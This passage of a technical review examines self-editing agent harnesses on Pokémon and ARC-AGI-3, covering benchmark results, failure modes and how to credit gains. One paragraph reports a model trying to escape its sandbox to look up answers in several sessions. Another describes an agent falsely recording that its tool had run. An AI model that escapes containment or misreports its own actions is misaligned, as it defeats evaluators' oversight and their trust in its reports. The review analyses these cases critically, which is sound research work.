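The game never restarts between edits, so the agent doesn't have to replay the opening after every update and can use a repair where it got stuck. Karten and colleagues also argue that the refiner can keep using failures it found earlier. Each pass reads only a recent window, so this presumably depends on what earlier passes wrote into the harness, and a failure the refiner overlooked then may be lost.

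#### Edits without a trial

When an agent never restarts, its edits take effect untested. Other methods test a change before keeping it. In *Self-Harness* (2026), the model proposes several small edits aimed at particular failures, and the system tries them on tasks it has set aside. It keeps only edits that improve performance without unacceptable damage elsewhere. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) describes a similar method that keeps a new harness separate from the working one until an evaluator has checked that it helps with current tasks and still handles old ones.

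Both methods need tasks the agent can repeat. A Pokémon agent halfway through a cave can't replay the cave with its old and new instructions and compare the results. The developers could save the game and try both sets of instructions from the same point, but a method that relies on this wouldn't work for tasks that nobody can rewind.

*Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) proposes a way to narrow down what to edit without replaying anything. Its agent works through a stream of separate tasks and retrieves lessons from earlier ones. After each task, it uses the trajectory to revise the lessons it retrieved for that task. This leaves far fewer lessons to check for faults, although the agent can still blame the wrong one. Credit assignment is harder in Continual Harness, because any of its four parts, or the model, may have contributed to a failure.

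### Results on Pokémon

Karten and colleagues tested the method on Pokémon Red and Emerald with Gemini 3 Pro, Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite. The lower baseline was the minimal harness. The upper baseline was a human-built expert harness with ready-made sub-agents, a path-finding program, a damage calculator and a list of objectives.

Continual Harness had three versions. One started from scratch. The other two inherited the harness from a successful earlier run, and only one of them could keep editing it. Each version had at least three independent runs (seeds), and the published figures are medians. With so few runs, small differences could easily be due to chance.

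With Continual Harness, the agent generally needed far fewer button presses to reach a milestone than with the minimal harness, and the method closed most of the gap to the expert harness. Karten and colleagues show this in graphs and don't give a percentage. Most of the remaining gap came from multi-turn battles and dialogue-heavy gyms. Their results for one condition on Red conflict. In the main text, the agent that inherited a harness and kept editing it beat the agent that started from scratch at every milestone, but in an appendix it fell behind even the minimal harness.

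On Emerald, they also compared how far the agents got in 24-hour runs with what the model calls cost. There were 31 milestones, ending with the third gym:

| Model | Harness | Milestones reached | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | Minimal | 98% | $215 |
| Pro | Continual Harness, from scratch | 100% | $130 |
| Pro | Continual Harness, inherited | 96–100% | $110–140 |
| Flash | Minimal | 77% | $30 |
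| Flash | Continual Harness, inherited and still editing | 80% | $42 |
| Flash-Lite | Minimal | 20% | $11 |
| Flash-Lite | Continual Harness, all versions | 3–13% | $11 or more |

For Pro, the method's main benefit was a 40% lower cost, since the difference between 98% and 100% is less than one milestone. In the 2025 competition, models without an elaborate harness made almost no progress. By the time of this test, a strong model could nearly finish the route with the minimal harness, which provided only a picture, a text map and some buttons.

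With Flash, the best version of Continual Harness reached about one more milestone than the minimal harness and cost $12 more, but results varied so much between runs that this is no real evidence of a benefit. With Flash-Lite, every version did worse than the minimal harness, reaching about one to four milestones, compared with about six without self-editing.

With Pro, the cost was lower even though the refiner makes extra model calls, partly because the agent wasted fewer moves. Karten and colleagues also credit the sub-agents, which receive only the information they need for a narrow job. The sub-agents used about a tenth as many tokens in total as the main agent, but this doesn't prove that delegation saves tokens, because the total would also be low if they simply ran less often.

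A Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Agent Scaffolding and Self-Adaptive Methods for Embodied, Long-Horizon Speedrunning in Pokémon Emerald* (2026), describes a closely related method, AutoEvolve. In 24-hour runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, agents that edited their own harness were at least as efficient as the expert harness over roughly the first 80% of the route. An inherited harness sped up the early game by up to 20%, but agents that couldn't edit it did worse as the game became harder. This supports editing throughout a run, since advice from the first gym may not help much at the third.

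#### Comparing routes with the shortest path

Navigation skills are the easiest in the game to check for improvement, because a program can calculate the shortest route. Karten and colleagues compared Gemini 3.1 Pro's self-written skills with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method that always finds the shortest path, on routes with obstacles between fixed entrances and exits.

At the start of a run, the routes produced by the agent's skills took nearly 50% more button presses than the shortest ones. The excess soon fell below 10% and stayed there for the rest of the 24 hours. An agent with an inherited harness did as well or better when it could keep editing its skills than when it could not.

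This is good evidence that the skills improved during play, since the comparison doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. But the graph covers only the best 10% of the navigation skills, so it doesn't show how good a typical one was. Karten and colleagues found that the agent never used most of the skills it wrote. A small set accounted for most of the calls, and the refiner greatly improved the skills the agent relied on. Some unused skills got worse after an edit, which did little harm.

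The agents learned to navigate better than they learned to fight or handle dialogue, probably because navigation gives clearer feedback. Twelve unnecessary steps on a route appear in the trajectory as twelve extra button presses. A poor choice in a battle may do no harm until three turns later, and the agent might have lost anyway. Karten and colleagues attribute most of the gain over the minimal harness to the skill library. They base this on how agents used the skills and how many presses the skills saved, which is weaker evidence than running the agent without its other components would be.

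### Why weaker models gain less

Flash-Lite may have written bad edits, or it may have failed to use good ones. The Pokémon experiments can't separate these explanations, because the same model both wrote the edits and used them.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, separated the two roles by having one model do the tasks and another update the harness. They tried many combinations of seven models on software, tool and general office-style tasks instead of games. It hardly mattered which model wrote the updates. On any one benchmark, the average improvement from the best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 percentage points. In one case, a nine-billion-parameter model wrote a skill with the same steps as one by Claude Opus 4.6, and either skill enabled Opus to solve a task it had previously failed.

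The models differed much more in how they used the harness. These are the results on SkillsBench, a varied set of tasks that agents can solve with saved skills, with the models in roughly ascending order of ability:

| Model doing the tasks | Runs in which it loaded a skill | Followed the skill, once loaded | Gain from updates, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 25% | 14% | 5.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45% | 44% | 7.0 |
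| Qwen3-235B | 96% | 35% | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 60% | 15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 73% | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 76% | 5.8 |

Qwen3-32B often failed before it had read any advice. In one task it identified the right skill but put the request to load it inside a larger command, so the system ignored the request. In another it loaded the skill but treated a procedure with several fallback options as a finished script, and when the script failed, it gave up without trying the alternatives. It also followed the instructions less closely over time. A language model that judged the runs scored its adherence, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.52 just after it loaded a skill and 0.13 at the end. Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.89 to 0.80.

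Lin and colleagues conclude that weak models benefit little, mid-level models benefit most, and strong models have less room to improve. The results on software tasks fit this pattern well, with Qwen3-32B gaining 4.4 points, Qwen3-235B 19.3 and Opus 2.6. The SkillsBench results fit it less well, since Qwen3-32B gained as much there as Opus did. A model's gain evidently depends on more than its ability to load and follow skills.

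These experiments don't explain why Flash-Lite got worse, since even the weakest model in them gained something. A longer prompt with more tools may have distracted Flash-Lite from the game, or its refiner may have introduced false instructions that it then followed. Giving Flash-Lite a harness that Pro wrote would help distinguish these explanations. If it still did worse than with the minimal harness, poor editing could not be the main problem.

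### Continual Harness on ARC-AGI-3

A model may know Pokémon from its training, so Karten and colleagues also tried the method on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, in a run they described in July 2026. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which played each game once without an explanation of the rules or a key to the colours.

The revised method also ran the refiner when the agent finished a level or lost, because the agent has most to learn at those moments. The harness now rebuilt the model's input only after a move in the game. Previously, rebuilding it after every tool call had interrupted the model's reasoning whenever the model edited a skill or analysed the screen.

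The other change was a confidence field for each memory. A score of 1 marks an untested guess, 2 weak evidence, 3 an unverified inference, 4 a rule the agent has confirmed once, and 5 a rule it has confirmed repeatedly. In the earlier example of coloured squares, the agent could store "squares remove walls of their own colour" at 2 after stepping on the green square, and raise it to 4 when the red square removed the red wall. The field lets the agent keep speculative ideas without presenting them as facts. But it doesn't verify them, so an agent that misreads the screen can record a false rule as confirmed.

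The comparison agent was Hermes, which can also save skills and memories. It used the same model and had an equivalent connection to the games:

| | Continual Harness | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 20.54% | 8.25% |
| Cost | $774 | $5,674 |
| Levels completed | 64 | 70 |
| Actions on completed levels, relative to the human baseline | 1.48 times | 15.30 times |

Hermes completed more levels than Continual Harness but scored much lower, because ARC-AGI-3 penalises extra actions heavily. In its best games, Continual Harness typically explored during the first few levels and then played the later ones almost as efficiently as the scoring allows.

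The agents stopped under different rules. Continual Harness abandoned a game once it had used five times as many actions as a human on a level, 5,000 actions in total, or $100. Hermes could continue to 10,000 actions, so part of the difference in cost comes from Hermes playing on when Continual Harness would have stopped. The action ratios are also hard to compare, because Continual Harness would have stopped before reaching 15 times the human baseline on a level. The difference in score is more convincing, since Hermes had more chance to reach later levels and still got less than half as many points.

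#### Saved skills and throwaway code

Karten and colleagues attribute much of the efficiency to saved skills, which produced 62% of Continual Harness's actions overall and over 80% in some of its best games. Hermes also wrote useful code, including programs to read the grid and find routes, but seldom kept it. Of its 18,717 tool calls, 86% ran code and only 0.07%, or about 13 calls, saved a skill or a memory. It often had to write the same kind of program again.

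In the game lp85, the refiner created most of the early memories by rereading the record after losses and periods without progress. As the rules became clearer, the agent made fewer edits to explore the game and more to solve it, and later levels took far fewer actions. In the game cn04, the agent combined a partial early account of the game with later evidence to form a precise, reusable rule.

These records fit the explanation that saved skills made the agent efficient, but they don't prove it. An agent that understands a game will call the same working routine many times, so frequent reuse could result from good play as well as cause it. Stronger models can also do well without a lasting skill library, as Opus 5 did in Berman's run.

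### Later systems

Other agents have since far surpassed 20.54%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists results that developers report themselves on the public games. Its Continual Harness entry dates from 18 June 2026. Rodionov's agent, which checks an executable game model against the record, scored 99.0% for $400 in an entry from 15 July. Retrodict, from 19 July, scored 99.9% for $654. It must show that a proposed rule reproduces the recorded history before acting on that rule. Continual Harness has no equivalent check, and Karten and colleagues name better checking of evidence as their next step.

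When Continual Harness appeared, a leaderboard entry called TELL, dated April, had already scored 43.9% for $1,406, more than twice Continual Harness's score at less than twice the cost. TELL builds up confirmed knowledge in a single memory file. The leaderboard's entries can use different models, so their scores don't show which way of adapting is best.

*Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made Continual Harness one part of a larger system, which scored 95.5% on the public games. The system also keeps a permanent workspace for running code and lets the model start sub-agents that can message one another. The model can no longer rewrite its basic instructions but can add notes to them. The system records each edit with the event that prompted it and its intended effect, so that someone can undo the edit later.

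The paper compares a score of 95.5% with an earlier 30%, but the 30% comes from outside results, not a matched run. Prime Agent's instructions for these games also draw on Fox and colleagues' log-searching agent. The 95.5% score therefore doesn't show how much the model gained by editing its harness.

The system also ran for much longer in a seven-day game of Factorio, in which players build automated factories. With Claude Sonnet 5, the agent researched 24 of 196 technologies and created 633 sub-agents, with at most seven running at once. At one point it reset the world and fell from five technologies to one, then recovered. There was no matching run without the refiner, so it isn't clear how much its edits contributed to the recovery.

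#### Is editing better than trying again?

An agent that edits its harness uses computation that could instead go to more attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two uses with equal budgets. The agents edited their harnesses between runs, but the same question applies to edits made during a run.

On 89 command-line tasks, editing the harness worked no better than making repeated independent attempts. Averaged over three models, a single attempt succeeded 68.2% of the time. Agents that made five independent attempts and picked one as the best succeeded 72.3% of the time. Agents that revised their harness for each task over five attempts succeeded 71.8% of the time, and those that developed one shared harness for all the tasks succeeded 67.4% of the time. The agents had no test results to guide them in this comparison,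 but repeated independent attempts also did better than harness editing when test results were available.

The results were different in games. On ARC-AGI-3, agents that revised the harness for each game did 80% better than agents that used the same budget to refine their play with a fixed harness. On another set of games, the advantage was 11%. The researchers suggest that games suit this method because their rules are unfamiliar and they give feedback throughout play. In a command-line task, an agent may learn only that its final answer failed, while in a game it can see which level it reached and what happened after every move.

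## False lessons, loops and forgetting

An agent that can change its own notes, programs and instructions can also make them worse. Four failures can look alike from outside because each leaves the agent stuck. Suppose the agent is at a red door that a red key opens.

- It may have stored a false belief, such as a note that the door opens if the player waits.
- It may be in a loop that feedback doesn't break. It pushes the door forty times and sees it stay closed forty times, but goes on pushing.
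- It may have a useful lesson that it never consults. The rule about red keys is in a file it doesn't open.
- It may have made an update that damaged something that worked. It used to open red doors, then shortened its notes and lost the rule.

Each failure needs a different repair. Deleting the note removes the false belief. The evidence of a loop is already in the record, so breaking it requires something that detects the repetition. The unread rule has to be included in the model's input, and restoring the old notes undoes the harmful update. Real cases often combine several of these failures. For example, a false belief can keep a loop going for hours.

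### False beliefs that stay in the context

In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In the later remakes, he wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in Blue. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed up the two versions and, according to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), spent many hours looking for the Tea or trying to give it to the guard.

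This mistake came from training, not play, but such an error enters the carried state once the agent writes it into its goals or summaries. The harness kept both in the input and compressed the older summaries again every 1,000 turns. If an error is in several of these places, correcting one isn't enough, because a model that reads a false goal is likely to base its next summary on it. *Gemini 2.5* calls this context poisoning and reports that it could take a very long time to undo. At one point the agent planned to enter and leave a house in the hope that a guard would move.

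The harness already had a critic called Guidance Gemini, a separate model call that reviewed play every 25 turns and was supposed to point out hallucinations. But Google lists it among the causes of the agent's fixations. It read the same context as the main model, so it probably took in the same false statements.

For the second run, the developer told the model to play as if it had never seen the game. The model then avoided several of the mix-ups with other versions, but the instruction may also have kept it from using knowledge that would have helped in a few critical places.

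### Wrong rules from correct observations

A false belief can also come entirely from play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. The analysis found three main error patterns.

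In the most common failure, the model saw what an action did but didn't work out how to use it. The game cd82 requires the player to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. Opus 4.7 knew by step 4 that one action turned the bucket, and by step 6 it had seen another action apply the paint. It never worked out how to combine the two actions, and it scored zero.

Models also mistook a game for one they knew from training. GPT-5.5 played ls20, the game about matching a carried symbol to a goal, as if it were the arcade game Breakout, and wasted actions on tests that made sense only in Breakout.

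Finally, a model could finish a level without understanding why its actions worked. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported the active character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them. The model extended its false theory to "click each target to fill it" and never recovered.

The ka59 error is especially hard to correct because the feedback was positive. A lucky win makes a wrong theory look confirmed, so the agent has less reason to reconsider it than it would after a loss.

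Opus 4.7 tended to commit to a wrong theory early, while GPT-5.5 considered more theories, including correct ones, but didn't settle on any. In the game ar25, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect and then went back to comparing the game with Tetris, Frogger and Pong. This may be partly because the harness at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so it lost earlier conclusions. GPT-5.5's reasoning was also unavailable from the scored runs, so ARC Prize studied separate runs that prompted it to explain itself more fully.

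Newer models score far higher. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% in July, and by September ARC Prize had measured GPT-6 Astra at more than twice that, even with the Standard harness. The study of 160 runs is still useful for understanding how agents arrive at false rules, but not for estimating how often current agents do so.

### Revising a lesson after it fails

A false lesson can still mislead an agent after it writes a true one. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* illustrates this with an agent that correctly sorts 3, 7 and 4 in descending order and writes the lesson "put larger numbers first". The next task asks for ascending order. The harness retrieves the lesson because the tasks contain similar numbers, and the agent gets the answer wrong. It then writes a new lesson about putting smaller numbers first, but the old one stays in memory.

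The paper's method, ReHarness, instead changes the old lesson to "larger first only if descending". Anything it adds must come from the experience that produced the old lesson, which stops the model from pasting in the latest answer.

In one test, the agent had learned that the answers in a database were in the price column "prc". The designers then added a second column, "prc_v2", and the agent failed because it checked only the old one. ReHarness changed the lesson so that the agent would list every column that looked like a price. Two tasks later, the agent checked both columns and found the answer in two queries.

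The paper measures improvement as a share of the gap between the same model without memory and a perfect score. On six series of tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, the agent closed 21.7% of the gap when it revised its lessons and 14.4% when it didn't. On poker, one of the six, revision raised the result only from −1.2% to 0.9%. A good decision in poker can lose to hidden cards, so an agent that revises its lessons after a loss may change a lesson that was right. Pokémon battles also involve chance and hidden information, so they probably pose the same problem.

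### The Power Plant loop

In August 2025, the Gemini Plays Pokémon agent spent 1,003 turns of Yellow Legacy, or about three and a half hours, trying to fly to a place it couldn't fly to. Karten and colleagues reconstruct what happened:

1. The agent decided to go to the Power Plant. It opened the menu to use Fly, a move that takes the player to a town they have already visited, but kept overshooting its target in the list of creatures.
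2. It deleted an old menu tool and wrote a new one, `fly_menu_navigator`, which was meant to choose the next button and press it automatically.
3. It left itself a permanent instruction to use the new tool properly and "trust its output". In the same note, it criticised itself for not having used a new tool immediately.
4. It called the tool in the wrong format. To run a tool of this kind, the agent had to enter "tool" in the list of buttons to press. It expected to scroll down the list of towns, so it entered "Down". The harness ignored the tool, pressed Down and returned control to the agent.
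5. The agent recorded that the tool had run and had recommended Down. It sent exactly the same call 842 times.
6. The cursor returned to Lavender Town, where it had started. The agent concluded that it had seen every destination and that the Power Plant wasn't one of them. It closed the menu and walked.

The paper places the agent near Cerulean City during the loop, but according to the agent's reasoning, it was in Lavender Town, which fits its later walk north to Route 10.

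Two false beliefs kept the loop going. One was the agent's belief that its tool was running. Little on the screen contradicted this, because a working tool would also have pressed Down. Only the harness had the information that the tool had not run, and it apparently returned no error.

The agent also believed that the Power Plant was somewhere on the list. No single screen could disprove this, because the Power Plant might have come next. To discover the mistake, the agent had to remember which towns it had already passed. The list has only about a dozen entries, so unless most of the button presses failed to register, the cursor must have cycled through it many times before the agent concluded that the Power Plant wasn't there.

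#### Why the written self-checks didn't help

The agent regularly had to complete a self-assessment with at least eleven points. About 200 turns before the loop ended, it wrote under the eleventh point that it had not tested whether the Power Plant was a Fly destination, and that cycling through the menu would test this. It added, "I am mindful of confirmation bias," but then carried on as before.

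The agent had identified a real doubt and a suitable test, and that test eventually ended the loop. But it had not specified what result would make it give up. A better check would have been "If I see Lavender Town again, I will leave the menu", because it links a specific observation to a specific action.

The self-assessment also missed the fault in the tool call. The same model wrote the assessment from the same carried state, which included an instruction to trust the tool. Nothing outside the model compared the agent's account with what the harness had run.

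Ordinary code in the harness could have done this by rejecting a call that names a tool without running it, or by interrupting the agent after twenty identical calls. A check like Schema's, which compares each predicted screen with the real one, might not have been enough, because the cursor was probably moving as the agent expected.

Karten and colleagues don't report that the agent ever found the format error or deleted the instruction to trust the tool. They found that it created most of its tools within the first 50 to 200 turns of getting stuck. After more than 500 turns, it stopped creating tools and repeated itself instead.

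*Gemini 2.5* describes a similar problem in Pokémon Blue. Once the context grew well past 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google calls this observation anecdotal. If it is right, a loop can reinforce itself, since every repetition adds another example to the history. That would be a reason to keep old moves in a searchable file, as Fox and colleagues do, rather than in the model's context.

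### Skills and memories that go unused

An agent may write a good lesson and never use it, as the weakest model tested by Lin and colleagues often did. In the Continual Harness experiments, Karten and colleagues tracked each skill from its creation. The agents never called most of the skills they wrote, and only some of those they did call ever gave a successful result.

The agents also never used most of their memories. At every step, an agent saw the titles of all its stored memories, but it had to make a tool call to read the full text of one. The researchers counted a memory as used if the agent opened it, cited its identifier or ran a skill stored in it.

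Agents that inherited memories from an earlier run did better. They consulted those memories in difficult places such as Mt Moon, a cave in Pokémon Red, while agents that started from scratch wrote many memories but rarely reread them. One possible reason is that an agent without inherited notes still has much of what it recently learned in its context, so it has less need to look it up.

A low rate of memory use is not always a failure. An agent that has left a town for good doesn't need its notes on the shops there, and a note's title, such as "guard wants a drink", may be all it needs to read. A more informative measure would be how often an agent got stuck while the answer was in its memory, but the published figures don't show this.

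Agents can also stop using tools that work. When the creatures in its party were close to fainting, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly wrote that it had to heal them or escape. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the model's reasoning seemed to get worse at these times, and it stopped calling its route-finding specialist for whole stretches of play. This happened often enough for viewers of the livestream to notice. The specialist was still available and hadn't changed, so repairing or replacing it wouldn't have helped.

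### Updates that break what worked

In Pokémon Red, some Continual Harness agents inherited a harness and kept editing it. Karten and colleagues write in the main text that these agents beat those starting from scratch at every milestone, but in an appendix they describe a regression that left the agents performing worse than even the minimal harness.

Another possible explanation, given in the appendix, is that from around step 213 the agents called newly written sub-agents more than inherited ones, which had already been repaired many times. The new ones succeeded less often. Only 6.4% of sub-agent calls in these runs went to inherited sub-agents, compared with 100% in the equivalent runs on Emerald. The agents also cut their use of sub-agents to a handful of calls, so delegating less may have hurt more than the quality of the new sub-agents. The conflicting accounts of the Red results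 could both be partly true if the agents started quickly and then stalled, but "every milestone" would still be an overstatement. Until someone resolves the conflict, the Red results are poor evidence that continued editing either helps or hurts.

#### Harness-level forgetting

*Harness Continual Learning* calls this kind of damage harness-level forgetting and gives a way to measure it. It happens when an agent could do something reliably before an update to its harness but can't afterwards, although the model's weights are the same. This can happen even if the update doesn't change the lesson itself. For example, a new memory can displace an old one in search results, or a changed rule for choosing tools can break a routine that used to work.

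To measure forgetting, the researchers set aside examples from earlier tasks, which they call anchors. The agent can't see them when it plays or edits its harness. Let $H$ be the current harness, $\tilde H$ the proposed new one and $A$ the set of anchors, and let $q(H,a)$ be 1 if the agent solves anchor $a$ with harness $H$ and 0 otherwise. The loss is

$$D = \sum_{a\in A} \mathbf{1}\left[q(H,a)=1 \text{ and } q(\tilde H,a)=0\right],$$

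the number of anchors that the agent could solve before the update but not after it. Suppose the old harness solves anchors 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the new one solves 1, 2, 3 and 5. The total is four either way, but $D=1$, because the agent has lost the ability to solve anchor 4.

The remedy is to test every update before adopting it. The system keeps the new harness only if it improves results on the current task, produces valid output, and has a loss $D$ no greater than a limit $B$. The agent may lose no anchors when $B=0$ and any number when $B=\infty$.

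The paper compares these two settings on several series of tasks. "Forgetting" here is the average drop from an earlier task's best score to its final score, in percentage points:

| Tasks and model | Final score, $B=0$ | Final score, $B=\infty$ | Forgetting, $B=0$ | Forgetting, $B=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 61.7 | 63.0 | 2.6 | 10.9 |
| Text, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 70.7 | 76.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
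| Text, Qwen3.6-27B | 62.0 | 66.2 | 1.3 | 7.9 |
| Text, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.3 | 60.1 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Images, Qwen3.6-27B | 68.9 | 68.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The strict limit reduced forgetting in all five comparisons, but it also lowered the final score in three of them. With Qwen3.6-27B on text, the strictly limited agent finished at 62.0%, the same score the model got with no harness updates. An agent can show low forgetting because it has learned nothing, so a low figure is a good sign only if the score has risen.

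A small allowance for lost anchors may work better than either extreme. In the DeepSeek-V4-Flash test, a limit of one lost anchor per update gave a final score of 63.5% with 1.2 points of forgetting. The score differences are small, so another run might rank the limits differently. Some forgetting remained even when no lost anchors were allowed ($B=0$), because the anchors are only a sample of what the agent could do before.

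The method is hardest to apply to games. In AlfWorld, the household text game, and in Minecraft, replaying old tasks could alter the state of the game, so the researchers had a language model read the records of earlier tasks and judge whether to accept each update. The AlfWorld figures therefore test the model's judgement rather than the strict rule. In Minecraft, the agent completed all 50 tasks in a series, while an agent with a fixed harness stopped making progress after 15. But the first agent had no limit on forgetting, and the researchers didn't systematically retest completed tasks, so it may have lost some earlier abilities.

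## Whether the model, the harness or its builder did the learning

When an agent gets a high score in a game that nobody explained to it, the natural conclusion is that it learned the game by playing. That follows only if four things are true:

1. The model did not know the solution before the run.
2. The harness contained no knowledge of the game.
3. The gain arose within the run, and nobody produced it by choosing the best of several runs.
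4. The gain disappears when someone removes the carried state.

The credit for a score may belong to the model's training if the first premise fails, to the person who built the harness if the second fails, and to luck if the third fails. The fourth premise connects the score to what the agent carried forward from its own play. Most of the high scores in this field fall short on at least one of these premises.

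### What the model already knew

Pokémon guides are in the model's training data. Karten and colleagues started Continual Harness with only basic tools and a generic prompt, which removed knowledge of the game from the harness but not from the model's weights. An agent that needs fewer button presses as it goes on may therefore partly be getting better at applying what it already knew.

A game released after the training data ends is a better test. OpenAI points to a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game that came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. The training data can't have included a guide to that game, though it probably included plenty about the first Slay the Spire.

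The ARC-AGI-3 games have no predecessors, but the public ones have been online since March 2026. Several of the best public scores come from Claude Opus 5, whose training data runs to May and so could include those games. A model can also benefit without having memorised a solution. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an example from the older ARC puzzles, which are grids of numbers that stand for colours. Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. ARC Prize suspects that frontier models have trained on so many similar puzzles, perhaps millions of generated ones, that they no longer need to adapt much during the test. This is one reason it designed the private ARC-AGI-3 games to be unlike the public ones.

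An agent may also look for the solution during the run. When Jeremy Berman put GPT-5.6 Sol in the coding environment he had used for Opus 5, Sol tried to get out of its sandbox and find answers online in 7 of 25 sessions, according to 凤凰网. The sandbox had no internet connection. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes earlier versions of its harness that could leak information to the agent, and explains how the current version closes the leaks found in the paper's audit.

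### What the builder put in

Some harnesses explicitly include knowledge of the game. The expert Pokémon harness had a path-finding program and a damage calculator, which needs a chart of which types of attack beat which creatures. An agent with those tools doesn't have to learn how to find a path or how attack types match up.

A builder's knowledge can also be harder to see. The agent in *Executable World Models* gets the same prompts in every game, with no hints or code for any particular one. But an instruction to write the rules as a program and simplify it reflects a view of what these games are like. In *Tycho*, Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) compared four ways of organising an agent on all 25 public games, then ran the one they selected with other models on the same games. The games can influence that choice even if nothing in the harness refers to them.

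*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* measured how large this effect can be when models are the builders. Each model wrote a harness, received the records of its play on five public games, and revised the code twice. It received no feedback on twenty other public games. Over 27 attempts, the revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the five games and by 2.80 points on the other twenty, though the second figure is compatible with no gain (95% interval −1.44 to 7.35). Average scores on the two sets were almost the same before the revisions, at 26.1% and 24.5%. Human builders may generalise better, but if they tune a harness on the public games and report a score on those same games, that score can also overstate how well the harness works on others.

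Private games are the best protection against builders tuning their agents to the test games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56% on fully private games. A builder's work still matters on private games, as it did in the entry that Frieder describes.

### Keeping the better run

Schema's first published scores are the clearest case of selection among runs. Zeng and colleagues first played every game with Claude Opus 4.8, reran each game that scored below 80 with the stronger Claude Fable 5, and kept the higher score. For the GPT result, they used GPT-5.6 Sol at xhigh effort and then at max. They applied the rule consistently and published it, but keeping the higher score raises results even if the second attempt is no better on average.

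Suppose an agent scores 100 on a game half the time and 40 the other half, depending on an early guess. Its average is 70. Now rerun the game whenever it scores 40, and keep the better result:

$$0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times (0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 40) = 85.$$

The rule adds 15 points even though the agent has learned nothing from the first attempt. In Berman's test, giving Opus 5 two chances at each game raised its score from 96.2% to 99.3%.

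Later tests settled most of the doubt about Schema. Fable 5 and Sol at max effort, each used alone throughout, scored slightly above the July results that mixed models or settings. Opus 4.8 did much worse by itself, so the July figure of 98.98% overstated what that model could do.

Selection can also be accidental. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* ran one unchanged harness ten times on the same twenty games. The scores ranged from 43.4% to 55.4%, with a standard deviation of about 4 points. The run originally reported, at 53.6%, was the second highest. If other harnesses vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of $4\sqrt{2} \approx 5.7$ points, and a gap of less than about 11 points could easily be due to chance. Scores on individual games vary far more, with a median standard deviation of about 19 points.

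### Removing the carried state

The closest experiment to the one the fourth premise requires is in Wang and colleagues' study of harness editing. They ran two models on the 25 public games, with 2,000 actions per game, using versions of VISTA, a harness that shows the agent the game as a picture. In one version the memory system was switched off, in another the agent could write and revise memories during play, and in a third it could also write skills, tools and hooks (code that runs automatically at set moments).

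| What the agent could build up during play | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| No saved memory | 43.3% | 21.1% |
| Memory | 59.3% | 25.9% |
| Memory, skills, tools and hooks | 77.5% | 38.2% |

The total gains of 34 and 17 points are probably too large to be chance, and they are good evidence that agents benefit from what they build during a game. Terra's gain of 4.8 points from memory alone could be chance. The premise calls for a slightly different test, in which an agent learns something and then has it deleted. Wang and colleagues instead withheld the means of saving things from the start.

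Even when done properly, deleting one part of an agent's carried state can understate or overstate how much the agent learned. When Fox and colleagues wiped their agent's notes, the score barely fell if the agent still had a searchable log, because the log held the same information. Conversely, deleting the private reasoning of a model trained to keep it may lower the score for reasons unrelated to anything the agent learned about the game.

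The table also shows that the credit can't be divided into shares, because the split depends on which change we count first and neither order is more correct. Moving from Terra without memory to Opus with the full set of tools adds 56.4 points. If we change the model first, the model accounts for 22.2 points and the carried state for 34.2. If we change the carried state first, it accounts for 17.1 points and the model for 39.3. Opus, the better model, gained twice as many points as Terra from the full set of tools, though the two gained about equally in proportion to their scores without memory.

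*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 85.1% in its harness with the 13.3% ARC Prize measured on the public games, and attributes the 6.4-fold difference to the harness. But GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% in the same kind of harness, so the choice of model made a difference of 35 points. Constantin (2026) cites GPT-6 Astra's two scores and credits only the harness in the headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Yet Sol had also played with retained reasoning and compaction, and reached only 38.3% on the public games. Astra needed the better harness to reach 99.9%, but a weaker model would not have reached that score with the same harness.

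### AVO's 100%

In August, NVIDIA (2026) published a comparison of this kind using AVO, originally a coding agent for speeding up programs that run on graphics chips. AVO has a persistent memory of earlier results and reasoning, and a supervisor that watches for stagnation or repeated cycles and can redirect the main agent. With Claude Opus 5, AVO completed all 183 levels of the public ARC-AGI-3 games in 6,624 actions and scored 100%. NVIDIA described this as raising the model from a 30% baseline.

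The 30% comes from ARC Prize's July test of Opus 5. Almost everything except the model differs between the two tests:

| | ARC Prize's test | AVO |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 55 semi-private | 25 public |
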